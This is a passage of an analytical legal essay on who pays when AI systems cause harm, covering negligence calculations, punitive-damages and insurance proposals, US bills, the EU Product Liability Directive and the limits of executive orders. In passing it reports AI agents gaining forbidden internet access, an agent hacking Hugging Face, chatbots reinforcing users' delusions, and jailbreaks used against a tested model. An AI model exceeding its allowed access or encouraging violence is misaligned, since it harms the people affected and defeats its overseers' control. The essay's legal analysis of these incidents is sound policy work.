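**Misuse by someone else.** Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a customer's crime if the company could not have foreseen it. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

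Therapists in California have a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not have to meet the same standard. The comparison is imperfect, since ChatGPT has far more users than any therapist has patients and no license to treat them. But OpenAI can scan conversations automatically, so the number of users is not a complete excuse.

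A single event can raise several of these questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was spying on him. His estate and hers are suing OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers in state court, partly because whether ChatGPT caused his suicide is a separate question from whether it caused her death.

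**Harm by an autonomous agent.** An AI agent cannot be sued, so a victim has to connect the harm to a person or company. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, including causation.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would make a fairly good negligence case, because OpenAI staff had seen agents get forbidden internet access weeks earlier. But courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's main known costs were for investigating the attack and rebuilding machines. A state may have an easier route, since it can sue under consumer protection law without having been injured itself. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, and Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and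 Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a stricter approach for Britain, where a company can commit a crime by letting dangerous chemicals reach a river even if it was not careless. A developer could likewise be guilty if its agents escaped its control. Courts would not have to decide what staff should have noticed, but a conviction would not by itself compensate the victims.

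### Developer, deployer or user?

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a medication chatbot on a frontier model, and a customer is seriously injured after following its advice. The developer might be liable if the model often invented doses and the developer knew it. The pharmacy, as the deployer, might be liable if it removed a warning or never tested the chatbot on questions about drugs. If the customer deliberately bypassed the chatbot's safeguards, much of the fault could be the customer's.

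A jury can usually divide responsibility. If the damages were $10 million and the jury put 50% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the pharmacy and 10% on the customer, they would bear $5 million, $4 million and $1 million. In some states, the customer could collect the full $9 million from either company, which would then have to recover the other's share. The companies' contract might also require one of them to cover the other's losses.

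Garcia's case shows how a company further up the supply chain can be held liable. Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that the app was built with Google's technology and that Google's computing services were essential to it. Conway allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was defective, or if the company substantially helped integrate it and the integration made the final product defective. A frontier developer that only sells access to a sound model would therefore be less exposed to liability than one whose engineers help a customer build a dangerous product.

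### The negligence test in numbers

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but it is a useful model of reasonable care.

Suppose that a developer can spend $20 million on better safeguards for a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is:

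0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

If the safeguards would eliminate the risk, they would prevent $50 million in expected harm and cost $20 million, so it would be negligent not to buy them. If they would only reduce the risk from 1% to 0.7%, they would prevent $15 million in expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip them. The safeguards are worth their cost if they reduce the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points.

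In a real case, the two sides would argue about the 1% risk estimate. If the developer persuaded the jury that the true risk was 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $5 million. Red-team results are some of the best evidence of the risk, which could make a developer reluctant to run tests. But negligence also depends on what a company should have known, so a developer could be liable for avoiding standard tests.

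Strict liability would change developers' incentives. Suppose that the safeguards reduce the risk from 1% to 0.2%. They prevent $40 million in expected harm, so a careful developer buys them, but $10 million in expected harm remains. Negligence law leaves that cost with the victims, because the developer has done what the law requires. Strict liability would shift it to the developer, which would then have a reason to look for further precautions that a court might never think of, such as delaying the release.

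John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could make society worse off by discouraging AI systems that do far more good than harm. Courts see the people a system injures but not those it helps. The concern is reasonable because a developer may pay for all the harm its model causes while earning only part of the benefit. The objection is weaker against strict liability limited to catastrophes, which would not affect ordinary products.

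### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Now suppose that the developer has assets of only $1 billion and no insurance. If the model causes $5 billion in harm, the developer goes bankrupt and pays at most $1 billion. Its own expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The safeguards still cost $20 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy them, even if they eliminated the risk and saved society $50 million. It would need at least $2 billion in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made the purchase worthwhile.

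The largest developers could pay $5 billion. But a pandemic or an attack on a national power grid might cause trillions of dollars in damage, more than any developer could pay. If an AI model killed most of humanity, there would be no lawsuit. Ordinary liability therefore deters least where the potential harm is greatest, which is a strong argument for requiring tests and audits beforehand.

### Weil's punitive-damages proposal

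In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a model causes harm that could have been much worse. Developers would then pay for the catastrophic risk they took as well as the actual harm, before any catastrophe happens.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, after which the developer could pay almost nothing. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a smaller incident caused by the same kind of failure, such as an agent that briefly escapes control and damages one company's systems. The punitive damages for the smaller incident would be:

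$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

When deciding whether to release the model, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $1 billion, or $100 million on average. That equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer now has a financial reason to prevent it. Weil also supports strict liability for this kind of danger, and compulsory insurance so that developers could pay the awards.

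The proposal has several difficulties:

- **Estimating the risk.** Courts have no good data on unprecedented disasters. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the award would be $10 billion. Weil can reply that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably further from the truth.
- **No warning.** The method works only if smaller incidents tend to come first. A model that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe would never trigger an award.
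- **Existing law.** Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards will be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller incident caused $10 million in harm, Weil's award would be 100 times the compensation.
- **Secrecy.** A developer that might owe $1 billion for a near miss has a powerful reason to hide it. The proposal would therefore work better with compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

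The constitutional limit is probably the most serious near-term obstacle. Legislators could give developers fair notice by setting the formula in advance, but they could not remove the limit.

### Bills that would change who pays

Three American bills take different approaches. None appears to have become law, and the two federal ones, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends.

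Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. The bill would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, but the Raines would still have to prove causation.

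Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. If a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but generally not the developer. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, testing and limits. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. The act would not have affected Raine's case, because he used ChatGPT himself.

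California's SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had private organizations certify developers' safety practices. An early version gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, but it protects the verifiers themselves from many lawsuits.

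*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar but limited trade. It would protect participating developers from tort claims when users misuse their models. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model and for violations of statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer in tort. In a milder version, the law would presume that the developer was not liable, but the hospital could still win with strong enough evidence.

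The milder version, a rebuttable presumption, seems better. It would reward testing and audits while leaving victims a remedy if the developer had hidden a known danger. A complete safe harbor would make developers want certification, but once certified, they would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. It would also make a certifier's mistakes very costly for victims.

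### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Nuclear companies have long faced the risk of an accident that would bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount.

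*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences". Within the supply chain, only frontier developers would be strictly liable for them. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay from their own assets, and they would have to carry insurance.

In the earlier example, an insurer covering the full $5 billion would need a premium of at least $50 million to break even. If the $20 million safeguards removed the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $50 million, and the developer would save money by buying the safeguards. The insurer would first have to verify that they worked, so it might demand red-team results and an audit before selling a policy. That would make testing compulsory in practice for any developer required to carry insurance.

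*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI-related losses seen so far, but it distinguishes these from catastrophic risks. Insurers have almost no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Capping liability makes catastrophic risks easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. Making only the developer liable would give a deployer, such as an electricity company, less reason to use the model carefully.

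### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone furthest in changing liability law. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

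An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not negligence. Damage can include medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis.

The directive also makes evidence easier to get. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a great deal for AI, because even experts may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

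Developers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. A developer that never looked for a known kind of failure would have trouble using it, so the directive gives companies a further reason to test their models, though it does not require them to. The directive will not normally apply to a model that was on the market before the deadline. But if the developer later changes that model substantially, for example through a major update, the new version can count as a new product.

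## What an executive order could change about liability

A US president lacks the power over liability law that lets EU lawmakers make software count as a product. An executive order cannot give injured people a new right to sue an AI developer or, by itself, rewrite the state tort law under which most of them would sue. It could still affect who wins, mainly by creating evidence, shaping federal contracts and directing the agencies that punish false statements.

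### Who can create a right to sue

Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 contains the usual disclaimer of enforceable rights, which covers claims against "any other person", including AI developers. If a developer misled the NSA during the voluntary review and criminals later used its model against a hospital, the hospital could not base a lawsuit on the order.

A future president could leave that clause out, but courts would probably still refuse private suits. In *Traylor v. Safeway Stores, Inc.* (1975), five people sued Safeway in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for lacking the affirmative-action program that a 1965 order required of federal contractors. The judge rejected the claim because the order left enforcement to officials, who had to try persuasion before going to court, and private suits would have bypassed that process. The judge also doubted that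 a president could create a right to sue even if he tried. In 1964 and 1967, appeals courts had rejected the argument that individuals could enforce a similar contract clause because it existed for their benefit.

The Supreme Court similarly ruled in 2001 that a regulation can invoke a right to sue that Congress created but cannot create a new one. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that agencies "may play the sorcerer’s apprentice but not the sorcerer himself", in a passage reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Court’s Ruling*. A president therefore could not create a right to sue by telling the Commerce Department to write one into a rule.

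An executive order without a statute behind it also cannot change state tort law. The Supreme Court majority repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that state law gives way only to the Constitution, a treaty or a valid federal statute. An order can occasionally override state law if Congress has delegated the necessary power. In 1974, for example, the Court let an order on federal labor relations limit a state libel claim over a union newsletter. No statute delegates comparable power over injuries caused by AI models.

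Lawyer Peter Schildkraut warned companies not to assume that an executive order would shield them, saying that "conduct now can be investigated later once the political winds shift" (Arnold & Porter, *Peter Schildkraut Comments on Corporate AI Liability Risks in Bloomberg Law*, 2025).

### Standards and promises as evidence of care

An order could direct NIST to publish a detailed standard for red-teaming. If a developer skipped part of it and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyer could ask the company's witnesses why. The jury would not have to follow the standard, but it would have a specific benchmark for the company's conduct. The law firm McDermott sees a risk that even the voluntary framework under Trump's June order will become a standard of care.

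The September accord could work the same way. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as writing that its controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A company that never hired an auditor would have to explain why it skipped something its own leader called critical. The accord would be weaker evidence against companies that did not sign it. If courts relied heavily on such promises, companies might promise less in the future.

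A company can follow common practice and still be negligent. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug owners supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for testing its models too little even if its competitors tested just as little.

Some states give federal standards more weight. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defense to certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. When NIST revises that framework, companies generally have a year to comply with the new version or lose the defense. If a state passed a similar law for AI, a president could change what companies must do to qualify for the defense by ordering NIST to strengthen its standard, but the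 state could repeal the law at any time.

### False certification

A developer that lied about its tests to win a federal contract could face a suit under the False Claims Act. The law applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A developer found liable would owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

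Suppose an agency pays $100 million for a model because the developer falsely certified that it had completed the required red-team tests, and without them the model was worth only $60 million. The developer owes three times that $40 million loss, or $120 million, plus penalties. An employee who exposed the lie could bring the case on the government's behalf. If the Justice Department took it over, the employee would normally receive 15% to 25% of the recovery, which is $18 million to $30 million of the $120 million. This gives staff a strong reason to report a fake test.

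In a close precedent from cybersecurity, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claim that it had misled the government about its compliance with security requirements.

The main difficulty is materiality, because the lie must be capable of influencing the decision to pay. If an agency learned that the tests were missing and kept paying, the developer could argue that they never mattered. An order can help by telling agencies to have contractors agree that red-teaming is material to payment, as Trump's January 2025 order did for compliance with anti-discrimination law. Such a term would be good evidence of materiality, but a court could still look at how the agency behaved.

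The Act protects federal money, so the hospital in the earlier example would receive nothing. The Act also would not normally cover a false statement in a voluntary review that involved no payment. A separate criminal law covers material lies to federal agencies, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued in 2023 that the FTC could enforce that year's White House commitments by treating them as statements to consumers. The agency had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. Vague words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" make a promise harder to enforce, but the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer. It is fairly easy to check whether a company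 has kept a promise to hire an outside auditor, but harder to say when it has broken a promise of "robust" controls. The Cato Institute objects that no agency is clearly responsible for judging this and no threshold defines failure.

A president can influence what the FTC pursues. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes how Trump's December 2025 order led the agency to propose a policy against AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers. Another order could ask the FTC to treat "independently red-teamed" as a deceptive claim unless the developer has the test results. This would be similar to the FTC's earlier work, since the agency listed requiring companies to substantiate AI safety claims among its accomplishments (FTC, 2025).

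The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The investigation focuses heavily on whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behavior, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on October 1 that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC does not appear to have brought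 a case since.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but a settlement can impose duties that last 20 years. Facebook agreed in 2011 to independent privacy audits every two years, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require regular safety audits without a new statute. It would bind only that developer, and the FTC would first need a credible case against it.

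Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, but states can enforce their own similar consumer protection laws without the president's approval. In August, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke state law, according to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

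### Contract terms that allocate losses

Under the standard contract clause for commercial products, a seller does not have to pay an agency for the wider consequences of a defect in something the agency has accepted, unless the seller has given an express warranty. If an AI agent deleted a benefits database, the agency might get a refund for the model but still have to pay to restore the data.

A president could tell agencies to negotiate a different term for frontier models. For example, the developer might have to cover such losses up to five times the contract's value and carry insurance for that amount.

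This would protect the government but few others. A benefits recipient who did not receive a payment would not be a party to the contract, and the 1960s rulings suggest that courts would be reluctant to let her enforce it. The developer could also raise its price or decline the sale.

### Federal protection for developers

A president can more easily reduce a developer's liability than increase it, although the available protections are narrow.

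**Indemnities.** Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to cover contractors' losses from "unusually hazardous" work for national defense. Agencies have used it for missile programs and anthrax vaccine. The government pays claims that exceed the contractor's insurance, unless the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. An indemnity might suit a model that the Pentagon uses for cyber operations, but it would not cover sales to the public. Victims could still sue, and would be more likely to collect, but the developer would have less to lose from an accident. The government could offset this by requiring an audit before it granted the indemnity.

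The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits against sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. It caps their liability at a set amount of insurance and bars punitive damages. An AI tool that finds security flaws might qualify. But the protection applies only if the Secretary determines that an act of terrorism caused the harm, and an ordinary ransomware attack might not count as one. A general-purpose model that helped the attackers would also be a poor fit for approval as anti-terrorism technology.

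Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, according to govinfo's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. If Commerce demanded test results under the Act, a developer could hand them over without owing damages to a business partner for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Section 707 would be a poor defense for harm caused by releasing the model, because the demand would not require the release. It also does not make the government pay a company's losses, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 when makers of Agent Orange tried to recover what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

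The Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defense in *Boyle*, a 1988 case. A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the federal contract required. The Court held that a contractor is protected from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned the government of the dangers.

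In *Hencely*, six of the nine justices refused to extend this protection to a military contractor that had allegedly ignored the Army's instructions. A Taliban operative working under the contractor had built a bomb on a US base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier sued the contractor. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could give contractors broader protection by law.

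The defense generally does not cover a "stock model", meaning a standard product the government buys as it is, which would usually include public chatbots. A contract that specifies only a result doesn't help much either. In the Court's example, the government sets the cooling capacity of an air conditioner, and the manufacturer can meet that requirement and still add a safety feature that state law demands. Similarly, a developer could meet a federal test standard and take further precautions. Its defense would be much stronger if it had explained the danger of removing a particular safeguard and the Pentagon had then ordered the removal.

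### A federal pass in court

Suppose a future order requires frontier models to go to CAISI for testing before release. CAISI makes 3,000 independent attempts to get one model to help with a cyberattack, and all fail. CAISI passes the model, and the developer releases it in March 2027. In August the developer discovers a new jailbreak but takes three weeks to block it. During those weeks, criminals use the jailbreak to shut down computers at 200 hospitals, which lose $2 billion and sue the developer for negligence.

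The pass would be good evidence that releasing the model in March was reasonable. It would be almost irrelevant to the delay in August, so the hospitals would focus on the delay. They could also point out that 3,000 failed attempts do not rule out a success rate just under 0.1%, and that attackers can keep trying.

The pass would not get the case dismissed. No statute makes it a defense, the government did not design the model, and nobody ordered the developer to release it. If the developer gave CAISI a version with stricter filters than the one it sold, the hospitals could use the pass against the developer. The hospitals would still have to prove causation and overcome courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial losses.

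Developers might welcome a federal test even if passing it gave them no formal protection, because a pass could still serve as limited evidence in their favor. If a pass reduced a developer's chance of being held liable for $2 billion from 40% to 25%, the developer's expected loss would fall by $300 million.

A low score on Executive Order 14409's benchmark does not certify that a model is safe. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the order's review to operate as a classified intelligence function, so a developer might know that its model did well but be unable to prove it to a jury.

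### Should compliance protect a company?

Companies have a reasonable complaint if they do everything the government asks and a jury decides in hindsight that they should have done more. Legal protection would also encourage them to submit to tests. The White House showed some sympathy for the companies' complaint in March 2026, when it warned Congress in its child safety recommendations against open-ended liability that could cause excessive litigation, according to Mondaq's *White House releases national policy framework for artificial intelligence*. But it wanted to preserve general laws against fraud and consumer harm, as Retail & Consumer Products Law's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026) explains.

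The opposing argument is that a test covers only the dangers its designers considered, while the developer keeps learning about its model after release. If a pass gave complete protection, the developer in the example would have had less reason to hurry in August.

Medical devices are a useful comparison. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a statute passed by Congress blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 1996 the Court had refused the same protection to devices that went through a review averaging 20 hours. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra look much more like the shorter review.

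If legislators protect developers from liability, the protection should cover only the version and the dangers that an outside body tested, and it should end when the developer learns of a serious new problem. A president can't create this defense by order, but could tell CAISI to issue an unclassified certificate with each test, stating the version, the date, the dangers examined and the result. Both sides could then use the certificate in court.

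## A mandatory order clause by clause, and how courts would test it

Suppose that a president signs an order making frontier developers test their models, submit to audits and pay for harm. No such order exists, but a hypothetical one might have six clauses:

1. **Coverage.** The order applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any other model that reaches published danger thresholds for cyberattacks, biology or autonomy.
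2. **Reporting.** Every three months, the developer tells the Commerce Department about its training plans, security and red-team results. It reports serious incidents within 72 hours.
3. **Red-teaming.** Before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, the developer completes a set of tests and gives CAISI 30 days of access.
4. **Audit.** Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests and followed its safety policy.
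5. **Delay.** If a model fails a test, Commerce can delay its release for up to 60 days.
6. **Liability.** If the model causes a catastrophe, the developer compensates the victims, even if it was careful.

| Clause | Most plausible authority | Agency | Sanction | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | None of its own; it depends on the statutes behind the other clauses | Commerce | None of its own | Someone has to test a model to find out that it has reached a danger threshold |
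| Reporting | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Court order; fine of up to $10,000; up to a year in prison | Section 705 expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Red-teaming | Procurement Act | FAR Council and the agencies that buy models | Loss of the contract | It misses developers that sell nothing to the government |
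| Audit | Procurement Act | FAR Council and the agencies that buy models | Loss of the contract; triple damages for false certification | It has the same gap, and there are too few auditors |
| Delay | Export Control Reform Act | Bureau of Industry and Security | Fine of up to $1 million; up to 20 years in prison | It covers only foreign access, and perhaps not ordinary use of a hosted model |
| Liability | None | NIST, which can write a standard that courts may consider | None under the order | A president cannot create a right to sue |

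Only the reporting clause would bind every covered developer. A company with no federal customers would have to tell Commerce about any tests it ran but would not have to run any.

The reporting clause also depends on a law that Congress has let lapse more than once. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and again in late 2025. If section 705 lapsed again, the FTC could collect some of the information instead. LawAI points out that the agency can demand confidential business information for a study of an industry, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

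A company might avoid the delay clause by publishing its model's weights, because export rules generally do not cover software that a developer has published for anyone to use. Yet such releases most need testing beforehand. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

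### Other laws a president might try

LawAI's survey covers 11 groups of laws, deliberately including some long shots. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold an order that put safety terms in all federal AI contracts. It also suggests reaching developers with no federal customers by forbidding contractors to do business with any developer that ignores the terms. LawAI expected this to survive in court, but it wrote before Judge Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. That ban relied on a different statute, so the question is still open.

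The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, which are those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. It could argue that releasing a barely tested model is also unfair, though it would have to do so one company at a time.

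The remaining laws are less promising:

| Law | How it might apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | In a declared emergency, the president could close or take over data centers as devices that emit radiation | No president has used it, and courts may not accept that it covers AI |
| Foreign investment review | The government could attach security conditions to foreign investment in a developer | It applies only if there is a foreign investor |
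| Atomic Energy Act | Models able to work out nuclear weapon designs would need a permit | It covers only nuclear information and raises free-speech problems |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | The government could ask a judge to stop the release of a model that helps people make weapons | It might have to show that the developer knowingly helped |
| Select agent program, which controls dangerous pathogens | The health department could require safeguards on biology models | Courts would probably say it exceeded the department's powers |

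None of these laws could support the hypothetical order as a whole. But under the weapons laws, the government would have to convince a judge before it stopped a release, which might make a free-speech challenge easier to defeat.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president broad control over foreign transactions after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. LawAI suggests that he could use it to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or foreign developers to meet safety standards before selling in the United States.

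Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The Act lists what he may do with foreign transactions, such as investigate, regulate or prohibit them, but it doesn't mention tariffs or duties. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. He added that no earlier president had used the half-century-old Act to impose tariffs.

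A safety condition on foreign sales would be closer to the Act's wording. IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions and act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and presidents have regularly used it to block foreign dealings. So the ruling leaves some room for an AI order.

But the emergency required by IEEPA would have to come largely from abroad. A president could point to foreign hackers, as Obama did in 2015. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and LawAI finds it unclear whether model weights qualify. Most importantly, the Act does not cover a release to American customers.

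The ruling also makes it harder to fund the testing. If Commerce used IEEPA to charge developers a levy for CAISI's work, the developers could argue that the levy was an unauthorized tax.

### The major questions doctrine

Courts could also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress and helped defeat the vaccine mandate for contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting the country's electricity away from coal. The agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants.

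The tariff ruling did not settle how far the doctrine limits presidents. Roberts applied it to Trump's tariffs and refused to exempt emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

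The reporting clause would probably survive this kind of challenge, because section 705 expressly lets the government obtain information and a quarterly report is a small burden on a frontier developer.

The delay clause is much easier to attack. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that requiring government approval for AI models would raise a major question under the major questions doctrine. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The Court has applied the doctrine when nearly $50 billion was at stake. There also seems to be no precedent for using export law to keep a product from American customers.

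The government would reply that controlling dangerous exports is a traditional part of national security. Roberts left some room for this argument, because he rejected a foreign affairs exception only for tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone. The argument works well for controls on sending model weights to China, but not for rules on chatbots used within the United States.

### Who decides what the statute means?

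Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide the meaning themselves. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

This would weaken the delay clause. If Commerce argued that answering a prompt from Toronto is an export, a developer could cite the department's 2014 opinion on cloud software, which supports the opposite conclusion. A judge would have little reason to defer to the newer view.

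*Loper Bright* would also matter if Commerce tried to use section 705 to make developers run new tests. Congress can still expressly give officials discretion, as it did in section 705, but a judge would decide whether the power to "obtain information" includes ordering those tests.

### Public comment and court review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a binding rule as a proposal and consider the public's comments. Mark and Scher describe the usual schedule for an important rule:

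- The White House budget office reviews the proposal for up to 90 days.
- The public has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule.
- The agency responds to the comments and revises the rule.
- The budget office reviews the final version for up to another 90 days.

Even with a 60-day comment period, the reviews and comments could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. By then, the tests in the rule could be out of date.

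A president could speed this up. The budget office's review comes from an executive order, so another order could waive it. The Act's comment requirement does not apply to rules on military or foreign affairs, and agencies can skip it for "good cause". After the September 11 attacks, for example, an appeals court let aviation officials skip public comment on a rule that barred people they considered security risks from holding pilot's licenses. The DPA has its own procedure, which normally requires at least 30 days for comment.

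Courts can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. Commerce would have to explain why it chose 10^26 operations when a model just below that threshold may be equally dangerous. A judge would probably accept a reasonable explanation, since any fixed threshold separates some similar models. Commerce would have a harder time defending a decision to fail one company's model for a flaw it had overlooked in a competitor's.

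*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes Trump's June order for trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A mandatory order would have more trouble bypassing them, because it would impose a concrete legal duty that a developer facing a penalty could challenge in court.

### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

A developer could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment. The argument is strongest for source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing his encryption program. Courts ruled for him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code, which is written for machines. Its decision is also not binding precedent. Courts have since upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection, because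 the limits concerned what the software did.

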